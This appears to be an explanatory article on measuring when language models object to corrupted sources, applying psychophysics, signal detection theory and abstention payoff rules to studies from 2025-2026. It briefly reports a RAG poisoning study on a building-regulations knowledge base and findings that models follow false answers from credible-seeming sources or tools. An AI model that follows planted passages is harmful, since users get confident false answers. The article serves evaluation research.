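# Measuring How Much Corrupted Evidence It Takes Before an AI Model Objects

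## What a doubt threshold is and why one abstention score cannot show it

Language models increasingly answer from sources that someone gives them, such as a PDF, a spreadsheet, a recording, or the output of another program. These sources are sometimes wrong. A model's doubt threshold is the amount of error in a source at which the model becomes more likely than not to object to it. The methods for measuring this threshold come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how strong a stimulus has to be before a person reports it. Most studies that apply these methods to language models date from 2026.

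A user gives a model a company's annual report with 40 figures in its tables and asks how the profit margin has developed. In the original, every column adds up. A researcher then changes two figures, so that two subtotals no longer match their parts, and asks again. The researcher repeats this with five altered figures, then ten, then twenty, and finally all forty. By then, one division has more employees than the whole firm and a product holds 130 percent of its market. At some point the model should stop calculating margins and point out that the tables make no sense. The deliberate changes are the corruption, and their number, from 0 to 40, is the dose.

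### Objecting, abstaining and refusing

An objection is a response that flags the source as unreliable or declines to rely on it. Other responses can look similar without being objections. A model asked about the margin in 2019 may rightly withhold an answer because the report only starts in 2021, without finding any fault with the report. A model may also refuse to rewrite the tables so that a bank will overlook a debt, for reasons unrelated to whether the tables are accurate.

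Much of the literature files all of this under abstention. Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and give three grounds for it: something is wrong with the query or its context, the model does not know enough, or an answer would conflict with human values. Objections to a corrupted source would mostly fall under the first ground, next to vague questions and questions that nobody can answer. (Forensic examiners have their own form of withholding, the "inconclusive" decision.)

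A model can object and still answer, for instance by reporting that a subtotal is wrong and calculating the margin from the individual rows. A strict abstention score counts that as a failure. It also counts any abstention as a success, even if the model detected nothing odd.

Refusing a harmful request is a separate decision from objecting to corrupted evidence. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how well the refusals of 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A model judges the request when deciding whether to refuse, but it has to judge the source when deciding whether to object, so a model that is quick to refuse may not be quick to doubt a spreadsheet. Gupta and Tanwisuth also point out that standard safety evaluations often score a clarifying question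 as a refusal, which makes refusal counts even harder to interpret.

A single abstention score can combine results from many different situations. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test, pools 20 datasets covering six: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It excludes refusals made for safety or policy reasons. Its main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. For the models of that time, such as GPT-4o and o1, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. None of the six situations involves a document that somebody has tampered with, although a question with a false premise comes close. A model's average recall is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a falsified annual report.

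### The objection curve

Models often respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, so the probability that a model objects changes with the dose, and there is usually no single dose at which it starts to object. The rates below are invented, for two models that read the annual report many times at each dose.

| Figures altered (of 40) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
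| Model A objects | 4% | 22% | 50% | 81% | 94% | 96% |
| Model B objects | 4% | 5% | 8% | 19% | 50% | 96% |

Each row traces an objection curve, the probability of objecting as a function of dose. Psychologists call it a psychometric function. The threshold is the dose at which the curve reaches one half, which is five altered figures for Model A and twenty for Model B. When a quarter of the numbers in a report are false, Model B will still give its user confident margins about four times in five.

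At the low end of the curve, both models object to the clean report 4 percent of the time, which is their false-alarm floor. At the high end, where every figure is wrong and the dose is eight times Model A's threshold, Model A still fails to object in 4 percent of cases, which is its lapse rate. Fitting a formula to the objection rates gives the threshold and its margin of error.

Without the four middle columns, the two models look identical. Each objects to the clean report 4 percent of the time and to the ruined one 96 percent of the time. A benchmark that contains only clean and ruined sources measures only these two percentages. Adding more questions would not solve the problem, because it would only make the same two percentages more precise.

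Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, used a two-level design of this kind. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solve mathematics problems with software tools, and in half the trials they tried to replace one tool result with a plausible wrong one. With no instruction to check, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100 to 72.4 percent and Sonnet's from 100 to 81.5 percent. When a prompt made the models reconsider before submitting, both returned to 100 percent, and each wrongly flagged a correct tool result in one of 31 clean trials. But the wrong values do not lie on a common scale of error. In one trial the tool returned 88/5 where the answer was 16, an error of 10 percent, and Sonnet caught it after the prompt to reconsider. The study does not show whether Sonnet would have accepted 16.1, or caught 1,600 without the prompt.

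A single dose can also produce no objections. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fit to carry out and the other contains a reason to stop. One health log placed a person on foot at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. This implies a speed of 42 kilometres an hour, which is impossible for a walker but ordinary for a bus. None of the models whose runs they examined on this task objected, and some explained the gap away as "likely in transit". Some of them might have objected to a gap of 700 kilometres, so the result shows only that their thresholds are somewhere above 7 kilometres.

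Intermediate doses bring out differences that the extremes conceal. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, began with a video, a sound recording and a text that all depict the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replaced none, one, two or all three of these with material about something else, and asked a multiple-choice question that included an option to abstain. Human annotators determined when abstaining was right. These are the abstention rates for three of the ten models, on real recordings and without step-by-step prompting:

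| Channels replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 7.5% | 16.1% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |

Gemini 2.5 and MiniCPM have similar abstention rates at full corruption. With two channels replaced, MiniCPM withheld an answer on nearly a third of the questions, even though the annotators found that the remaining channel was almost always enough to answer them. Phi-4 starts at the same abstention rate as Gemini 2.5 but never comes near one half, so it has no threshold on this scale.

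Even four levels give only a coarse measurement. The human rate and Gemini's both cross one half between two and three channels, but the human rate jumps from near zero to near 100% while Gemini's climbs gradually. These figures also count abstentions rather than objections, and a model that picks "abstain" has not said whether it saw a conflict or failed to recognise the dog.

### Signal detection theory

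A curve shows where a model starts to object, but not why. Model B might be bad at detecting false figures, or it might detect them early but not object until the evidence is overwhelming. Fixing the first problem takes a better model, while a different instruction may be enough to fix the second.

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how people detect dim lights. A person who reports few flashes may have poor eyesight, or may be reluctant to report a flash that was not there. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) studied observers looking for light signals against a uniform bright background, and treated each report as a decision under uncertainty. Swets had borrowed the idea from wartime radar experts, according to *John Swets*, a profile from the Association for Psychological Science. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the mathematics to the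 University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote about ideal signal detectors. One part of the theory is much older. Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights will sometimes feel heavier, according to the theory's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

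Signal detection theory generalises this. The observer has some internal evidence on every trial, and the amount varies. For a model reading an annual report, we can think of this evidence as how wrong the report looks. Clean reports sometimes look a little wrong, because true figures can be strange. Corrupted reports look more wrong on average, but some look fine. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, one for clean reports and one for corrupted ones. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and responds "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Each response falls into one of four cells.

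| | Model objects | Model does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Source corrupted | Hit | Miss |
| Source clean | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Each row adds up to 100 percent, so the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA describe the whole table. Neither is enough alone. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 percent of people. A doctor who declares every patient healthy is right 99 percent of the time, and one who declares every patient ill finds every case, but neither has shown any ability to diagnose. Likewise, a model that objects to every source would get a perfect score on a test with only corrupted sources.

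The theory turns H and FA into two other numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve below which a given proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. The value is 0.84 for 0.80 and 1.64 for 0.95, and it is −0.84 for 0.20 and −1.64 for 0.05.

The formulas follow from the picture. The false-alarm rate is the part of the clean curve above the criterion, so the criterion lies −z(FA) above the centre of that curve. The hit rate is the part of the corrupted curve above the criterion, so the centre of that curve lies z(H) above the criterion. The sum of these distances, z(H) − z(FA), is the gap between the centres. This gap is d′, the sensitivity, which measures how well a model's objections distinguish corrupted sources from clean ones. A d′ of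 0 means the objections don't distinguish them. The midpoint between the centres lies d′/2 above the centre of the clean curve, and c is the criterion's distance above that midpoint. A positive c means the model is reluctant to object, while a negative c means it objects readily.

Suppose that three models read the same set of reports, half of them clean and half with ten altered figures.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct overall |
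|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Reluctant | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | +0.82 | 72.5% |
| Eager | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% |

For the balanced model, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c is 0 because the two terms cancel. For the reluctant model, d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 and c is 0.82. The eager model has the same d′ as the reluctant model, but its c is −0.82.

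The three models are nearly equal in ability but differ in how readily they object. Ranking them by hit rate would put the eager model first and the reluctant one last. Ranking them by overall accuracy would put the balanced model well ahead and tie the other two, even though the reluctant model misses half of the bad reports and the eager model objects to half of the good ones. Their thresholds also differ. The reluctant model's threshold is exactly ten altered figures, the number at which it objects half the time. The eager model already objects that often when no figures have been altered.

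Real models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues computed d′ and c for abstention, treating the tasks that called for stopping as the signal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same d′, 1.78 and 1.73, but c was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus, so GPT-5.5 needed considerably more reason to stop. Their main score, the share of pairs in which a model handles both versions correctly, does not show such differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 scored 59.5 and 59.4 percent on it, but Gemini completed 90.5 percent of the sound tasks and stopped on 65.4 percent of the others, while Opus completed 76.5 percent and stopped on 79.0 percent. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even starker contrast between gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, which score almost the same on a test of when to call a tool although one rarely calls it and the other usually does.

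Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Yes-or-no responses cannot show whether they are, so checking requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models on factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Judging sources is a different task, but this result is reason enough not to read much into a difference of 0.1 in d′. Cacioli also cautions that the theory is a way to break performance into components and does not explain how a language model works inside.

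Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also cause a practical problem because they make z infinite, and models that never object to a clean source are common. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials, so 0 false alarms in 31 trials becomes 0.5 in 32, or 1.6 percent.

### What "a consistent threshold" can mean

People who ask whether AI models have a consistent threshold may mean any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

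One question is whether a model responds the same way when given the same material again. Liu and colleagues ran their full benchmark three times on two models. On tasks that called for stopping, the outcome varied between runs in 16.2 percent of cases for GPT-5.5 and 37.3 percent for Kimi K2.5. Yet the share of pairs each model got right moved little, between 52.6 and 55.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 33.5 and 36.8 percent for Kimi. At the threshold dose, a model objects half the time by definition, so three independent runs would all agree only a quarter of the time. The curve should still repeat, even though single responses near its middle will not. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found less variation when they repeated part of their experiment. Correctness agreed across three runs in 57 of 60 combinations of model, problem and condition, and all three exceptions involved a corrupted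 tool result.

A model can pass that test and still have a different threshold for each kind of corruption. It may object to a sum that does not add up but accept an impossible date. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest this, although they did not test different amounts of corruption. On tasks where Claude Opus 4.7 had completed the sound version, it stopped on the flawed version in every case when a required tool was missing and in 96.2 percent of cases when a tool failed. When two pieces of evidence conflicted, which is the situation closest to a corrupted source, it stopped in 52.5 percent of cases.

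The remaining question is whether different models, given identical sources, begin to object at the same dose. On the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, the criterion c ranged from 0.01 for Opus 4.7 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash, and sensitivity d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These spreads make a common threshold seem unlikely but don't rule it out, because a model with high sensitivity and a strict criterion can object half the time at the same dose as a model with low sensitivity and a lax criterion. Two models may also have the same average threshold but disagree about nearly every document. Answering the question requires giving all the models the same sources at the same graded doses, then estimating the models' tendencies and the documents' difficulty together, as item response theory does for pupils and exam questions.

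## Deciding where doubt ought to begin

An objection curve shows where a model starts to object, but not whether that is too early or too late. To judge that, we need the warranted threshold, which is the dose of corrupted evidence at which objecting becomes the better choice. This threshold depends on how common corruption is and on how harmful it is to trust a false source compared with rejecting a sound one.

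### The payoff rule

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one and scores 0 for declining. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. A model that is 80 percent sure and answers anyway loses a point each time on average. For any penalty L, the break-even confidence is L/(1 + L), so it is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for 3 and 99 percent for 99.

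This kind of rule goes back to machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading worn or smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a penalty to each outcome in advance, and the machine minimises the expected penalty. It may reject a character instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses a version in which the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. The machine should answer only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, the probability must be above 80 percent.

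The points above express the same rule on another scale. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, so c is 0.1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for declining must be larger than for a right answer and smaller than for a wrong one. If declining were penalized as heavily as an error, guessing would always be at least as good.

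Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They proved that declining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero, while declining always scores zero.

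*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. The same incentive applies to a falsified annual report. A model that suspects the tables are false still has some chance of giving the expected profit margin, but gets no credit for objecting. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to favour the ones that object late.

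### From confidence to dose

The payoff rule sets a level of confidence, but a researcher controls the dose. To find the dose that matches that level, we have to work out how likely an answer is to be right at each dose.

Suppose the model knows how many of the annual report's 40 figures are false but cannot tell which. Calculating a profit margin takes two figures, profit and revenue. If k figures are false, the probability that both of those are correct is (40 − k)(39 − k) ÷ (40 × 39), which is 90.1 percent for two false figures and 85.4 percent for three. With a penalty of 9, the model does better to decline once three or more figures are false. Model A from the previous section, which objects half the time at five false figures, would object somewhat late, and Model B, which reaches that rate at twenty, would object very late. For a question that needs only one figure, answering and declining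 are equally good when four figures are false.

Real sources often repeat the same information, which changes the calculation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the model reads several passages that each give one of them. A researcher has corrupted each passage independently with probability f, and the model is given the value of f. Clean passages give the true answer, and corrupted ones all give the false answer.

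With a single passage, the answer it asserts is right with probability 1 − f, so if the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the model should decline to answer once f exceeds 10 percent.

With three passages that split two to one, either the majority is clean and the dissenter corrupted, or the other way round. The odds that the majority is right are

(1 − f)²f : f²(1 − f) = (1 − f) : f

which are the same as for one passage. The dissenting passage cancels one of the other two, and the limit is again 10 percent.

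When all three passages agree, the odds that they are right are (1 − f)³ : f³. Answering is the better choice if those odds are better than 9 to 1, which requires (1 − f)/f to exceed the cube root of 9, or 2.08. The model should therefore decline only when f is above about 32 percent.

In general, the warranted threshold depends on the majority's lead, which is the number of passages for the more popular answer minus the number against it. With a lead of k and a penalty of L, the threshold is 1/(1 + L^(1/k)).

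| Majority's lead | Example | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one passage, or 2 against 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 in agreement, or 3 against 1 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 3 in agreement, or 4 against 1 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 5 | 5 in agreement | 50% | 39% | 29% |

At a dose of 20 percent and a penalty of 9, a model should therefore answer when its three passages agree and decline when they split. Splits occur with probability 3f(1 − f), or 48 percent of the time at this dose. A perfect reasoner who reads many sets of three passages would never decline below a dose of 10 percent. It would decline on 27 percent of sets just above that dose, on half at a dose of 21 percent, on 63 percent at a dose of 30 percent, and on all of them above 32 percent. So an objection curve that rises gradually doesn't prove that a model is inconsistent, and scoring a model fairly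 requires comparing each response with the passages the model saw.

The results also depend on how the corruption works. If all three passages copy one original, they stand or fall together, and their agreement is worth no more than a single passage. The limit drops back to 10 percent. If there are ten possible false answers and each corrupted passage asserts one of them at random, agreement is worth much more, because corrupted passages rarely coincide. Two agreeing passages then justify an answer until f reaches 51 percent, compared with 25 percent when there is only one false answer to choose. (All eleven answers are again equally likely at the outset.)

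### The ideal criterion

So far the model has judged passages only by what they assert. Usually a source also looks more or less suspicious, and the model has to weigh how suspicious it looks against the base rate of corruption. Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off for doubting a source.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives it for an observer who wants the highest expected gain. For a model reading a source, objecting is better when the probability that the source is corrupted, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is clean, times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this is the case when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from a corrupted source as from a clean one, where

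β* = (clean odds) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The clean odds are the share of clean sources divided by the share of corrupted ones. Each cost is the difference between the wrong response and the right one for the same source. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at their midpoint and rises by d′ for every unit of evidence. The ideal criterion is therefore

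c* = ln β* ÷ d′

on the same scale as c.

Suppose that 10 percent of sources are corrupted, both mistakes cost the same and d′ is 1.5. The clean odds are 9 to 1, so β* is 9 and c* is 2.20 ÷ 1.5, or about +1.46. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, β* is 1 and c* is 0. For 1,000 sources, of which 100 are corrupted, the two criteria give these results:

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costing 9 |
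|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never object | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| c = 0 | 23 | 204 | 227 | about 410 |
| c = +1.46 | 76 | 12 | 88 | about 700 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy misses three quarters of the corrupted sources. The neutral criterion catches 77 of the 100 but produces so many false alarms that it does worse than never objecting. Once a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion does better than both alternatives.

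Landy's example of this tension is the airport baggage screener, who almost never sees a bomb but must not let one through. The rarity of bombs favors a strict criterion, but the harm a missed bomb could do favors a lax one. Research that Landy cites suggests that people are poor at finding the right balance when their target is very rare or very common.

The ideal criterion also depends on how well the model can tell corrupted sources from clean ones. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, show that when the two kinds of stimulus are not equally common, the criterion that maximizes accuracy becomes more extreme as d′ falls and approaches zero as d′ grows. If clean sources outnumber corrupted ones 9 to 1 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, c* is 0.73 for a d′ of 3 but 4.39 for a d′ of 0.5. A model with a very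 low d′ should almost never object, because the base rate is better evidence than its own impression.

Half of Liu and colleagues' tasks were flawed, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion is 0 for every model. Claude Opus 4.7's was almost exactly 0. GPT-5.5's c of 0.47 and d′ of 1.78 correspond to a β of about 2.3, which would be ideal if 30 percent of tasks were flawed, or if stopping needlessly were 2.3 times as bad as carrying on wrongly. GPT-5.5 was therefore too reluctant to object on the benchmark, but it may not be in an office where most tasks are sound.

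### Four ways to fix the right response

Anyone who builds a test has to decide which responses count as right. Researchers do this by computing a limit, setting a rule, asking people or scoring with a formula. These four methods can lead to different judgments of the same response.

A computed limit is a value that no genuine source could exceed, such as a physical maximum. Using one assumes that the limit is certain and that the model can be expected to know it. The limit is best read as an upper bound on the warranted threshold, because there may be reason to doubt a source before it becomes impossible. In the health log from the previous section, for example, a walking speed of 12 kilometres an hour would already have been odd.

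Researchers can use a rule that sets the right response according to how they built the source. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small language models five passages per question. The models were supposed to answer if three or all five came from the question's set of supporting passages, and to abstain if all five were lookalikes without the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) made questions about long documents unanswerable by corrupting most of the numbers on the relevant pages, and also removed random words to be safe. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

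Rules are easy to apply and leave no room for dispute about individual cases. But they assume that an answer is either available or not, and that a model should give it whenever it is available. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, when models had all five supporting passages and one of the study's prompts, the answers they gave matched the expected text only 56.9 percent of the time. Exact matching misses some correct answers, but taken at face value, that record would lose a model more than three points per answer if each wrong answer carried a penalty of 9. Most of the models should therefore have declined far more often under those payoffs, even though the rule lists answering as correct.

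A rule can also reward a model for declining everything. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) replaced the passage a question depended on and counted the prompts that different methods still answered. On the TriviaQA question set, nearly every method answered almost none of the corrupted prompts, but the study had set the methods so cautiously that they hardly answered the clean prompts either.

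Human annotation replaces the rule with people's judgement, as in the targets that Al Nazi and colleagues used for their mismatched videos and recordings. It relies on people agreeing with each other and on their tolerance for error suiting the eventual use. Agreement can be modest. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people classified a language model's corrections on a five-level scale with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the five levels into two raised kappa to 0.68.

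The same study had first used a language model as one of the annotators. Agreement on two levels was higher then, at 0.76, but the model used only three of the five labels across fifty judgements. High agreement may therefore mean that an annotator is not making the fine distinctions that a graded measurement of corruption needs.

A scoring formula assigns a value to each outcome, so nobody has to label individual cases as ones to answer or doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with the score "correct − λ × wrong", where λ is the penalty for an error. A model trained with a λ of 1 abstained on 154 problems from a set of hard mathematics problems. A model trained without a penalty solved 33.6 percent of those 154, compared with 88.5 percent of the whole set. A rule that models should answer every problem they can solve would count abstaining on that 33.6 percent as a mistake.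 But with a λ of 1, answering is worthwhile only if the success rate is above one half, so abstaining on all 154 was better than answering them as the other model did.

Formulas for setting a cut-off work only if someone knows how harmful each kind of error is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids part of this problem by having models state their confidence in each answer. It rewards correctness and adds a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Users can then choose their own cut-off, but the model's confidence in an answer does not show whether it noticed anything wrong with the source.

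In the passage example, the methods give different results when the passages split two to one at a dose of 20 percent. No physical limit applies. Under a rule based on whether the true answer is still somewhere in the passages, the model should answer. The majority is right 80 percent of the time, so under a formula the model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and decline if it is 9. Annotators might choose either, depending on the penalty they have in mind.

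### Is there a threshold for everyone?

If the right response changes with the penalty, one can object that there is no universal threshold and that calling a model too trusting makes no sense. Much of the literature supports the premise that the right response depends on what is at stake. Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a strategy is optimal only for a stated goal. Wen and colleagues let a system's designer decide how doubts about the question, the answer and its ethics combine into a refusal, and expect the choice to vary by application. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's load limit. The penalties for errors are usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

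The objection is right about universal thresholds, but an examiner can still set a threshold relative to a stated penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose writing that penalty into the question. The penalty may even be arbitrary, because a model that knows it can adjust, so a single model can be the best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others, and the ranking partly reflects the examiner's choice of penalty. How much models actually adjust is a separate, empirical question.

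A test of corrupted sources has to declare the base rate as well, since β* depends on both. It can then report the warranted threshold for several penalties, as in the table of passages above. For a single passage, the threshold ranges from 1 percent for a penalty of 99 to 50 percent for a penalty of 1. At any penalty in this range, a model should answer when the dose is below 1 percent and decline when it is above 50 percent. A model that still answers at 60 percent is therefore too trusting at all of these penalties. Disagreement about the right penalty within this range affects only the verdict on doses between 1 and 50 percent.

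Chow's rule also needs correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes. This is a serious problem for a system in use. It matters less for setting the standard in an experiment, because the researcher chose f and can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe. A model that answers because it is 95 percent confident, when the evidence warrants only 80 percent, has still missed the warranted threshold. But its mistake is in the estimate, and telling it about a higher penalty may not be enough to correct that.

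Declaring the penalties also makes the test less like ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely specify a confidence threshold. They also call their three outcomes (right, wrong and abstaining) deliberately simple. A model can also answer with a warning, which does the user little harm if the source turns out to be sound. Suppose a needless warning loses 0.1 points, instead of the 1 point lost by declining, and a justified warning prevents the whole loss of 9. For a single passage, a warning is then worthwhile once f exceeds 0.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 1 percent, while withholding the answer is unjustified below 10 percent.

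## Corrupting a growing share of the sources

The warranted threshold is a dose, so testing a model against it requires a scale of doses. The simplest scales count how many sources, or how many parts of one source, are false, as with the annual report with 0 to 40 altered figures or a set of three search results with zero to three false ones. (Other scales make a single fact more and more wrong.) Two researchers who both corrupt "two passages" may still give their models very different evidence.

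### Replacing sources or adding to them

Suppose a model reads three clean passages that all give the true answer. A researcher can replace some of them with false passages, or keep all three and add false ones. If the false passages all give the same wrong answer, the model sees these numbers of true and false passages:

| False passages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 3 true, 0 false | 2 true, 1 false | 1 true, 2 false | 0 true, 3 false |
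| Adding | 3 true, 0 false | 3 true, 1 false | 3 true, 2 false | 3 true, 3 false |

After two replacements, most passages give the false answer, but after two additions, most still give the true one. The difference is largest at a dose of three. Adding produces a tie, which is the clearest conflict possible, while replacing removes the conflict, so a model can object only if it already knows something about the subject. Objections could therefore become rarer between two replacements and three, even though they are supposed to increase with the dose.

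In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) always gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages, and replaced zero to three of them with false ones.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) added one, three or five false passages per question to a collection of British building regulations. Going from one to five raised the false passages' share of the references in an answer only from about 22 to 42 percent, because the answers also cited more of the clean text. The share of answers that gave the false value and omitted the true one rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent in one half of the questions and from 10.7 to 26.7 percent in the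 other. Studies that add sources should report both the number of false passages and their share of the references, since here the number rose fivefold while the share less than doubled.

### Whether the false sources agree

False sources can also support or contradict each other. As the previous section showed, agreement between passages is much weaker evidence of truth when all corrupted passages contain the same false answer than when each contains one chosen at random from many.

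Researchers don't always control whether the false passages agree with each other. Yigit-Sert told a language model to write passages that contradict the correct answer in a subtle but plausible way. The instruction didn't specify which false answer to give, so two false passages could form a majority for one answer or give two different ones. A builder can avoid this ambiguity by writing the false answers first and running each dose twice, once with a shared false answer and once with different ones.

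### Truth, relevance and credibility

A source can be false, beside the point or visibly untrustworthy, and the same percentage of each can have very different effects. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models claims to check against articles by professional fact-checkers, from which a language model had removed the verdicts. She then damaged 40 or 70 percent of the sentences in several ways. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on German claims at the 40 percent setting:

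| Treatment of the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Random unrelated sentences put in place of some sentences | 66.8% |
| Random sentences deleted | 49.5% |
| Details altered in the sentences closest to the claim | 30.5% |

Irrelevant text at the 40 percent setting hardly affected the model's accuracy. On English claims, inserting false details into the most relevant sentences at the same setting cut accuracy from 80.0 to 22.1 percent, and raising the setting to 70 percent lowered it only to 16.8 percent. Most of the fall therefore happened below 40 percent, where Shah tested no levels.

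These figures are not objection rates, because Shah counted a response as right only if it called the claim refuted, and the models could also answer "Not Enough Evidence" or "Conflicting Evidence". Those may be the best available responses to a tampered article, so part of the lost accuracy may be justified doubt.

A source's apparent credibility can affect a model's response separately from whether its content is true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a question and a wrong answer fixed and changed only who endorsed the answer. Models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and the official output of a lookup tool was especially persuasive. If a researcher replaces passages from an encyclopedia with false ones from a blog, both truth and credibility change, and the researcher can't tell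 which change made the model object.

### The dose requested and the dose applied

Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measures how a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, responds as more of its passages become false. Fasolino had to run the measurement twice. For each question, the model received three passages and was told to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they were insufficient. Three rules were used to corrupt the passages. The first swapped names, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The second changed numbers, turning 13,000 miles into 3,000. The third inserted a negation, so that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President".

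In the first experiment, the software calculated how many passages to corrupt from the requested share p:

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

The brackets round down, so a share of one third gives one passage. But the formula never returns less than 1, so a share of zero also gives one passage. The four levels were meant to be zero, one, two and three corrupted passages but were actually one, one, two and three, so the low end of the scale had no clean condition.

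At the supposed zero dose, the model sometimes wrote that the context placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, which suggested that some passages were corrupted. Fasolino had also run every question with untouched passages. In 14 cases the model was right with the untouched passages and wrong at the "zero" dose, while the reverse happened once. A reviewer thought this was too lopsided to be random variation and asked Fasolino to look for a fault.

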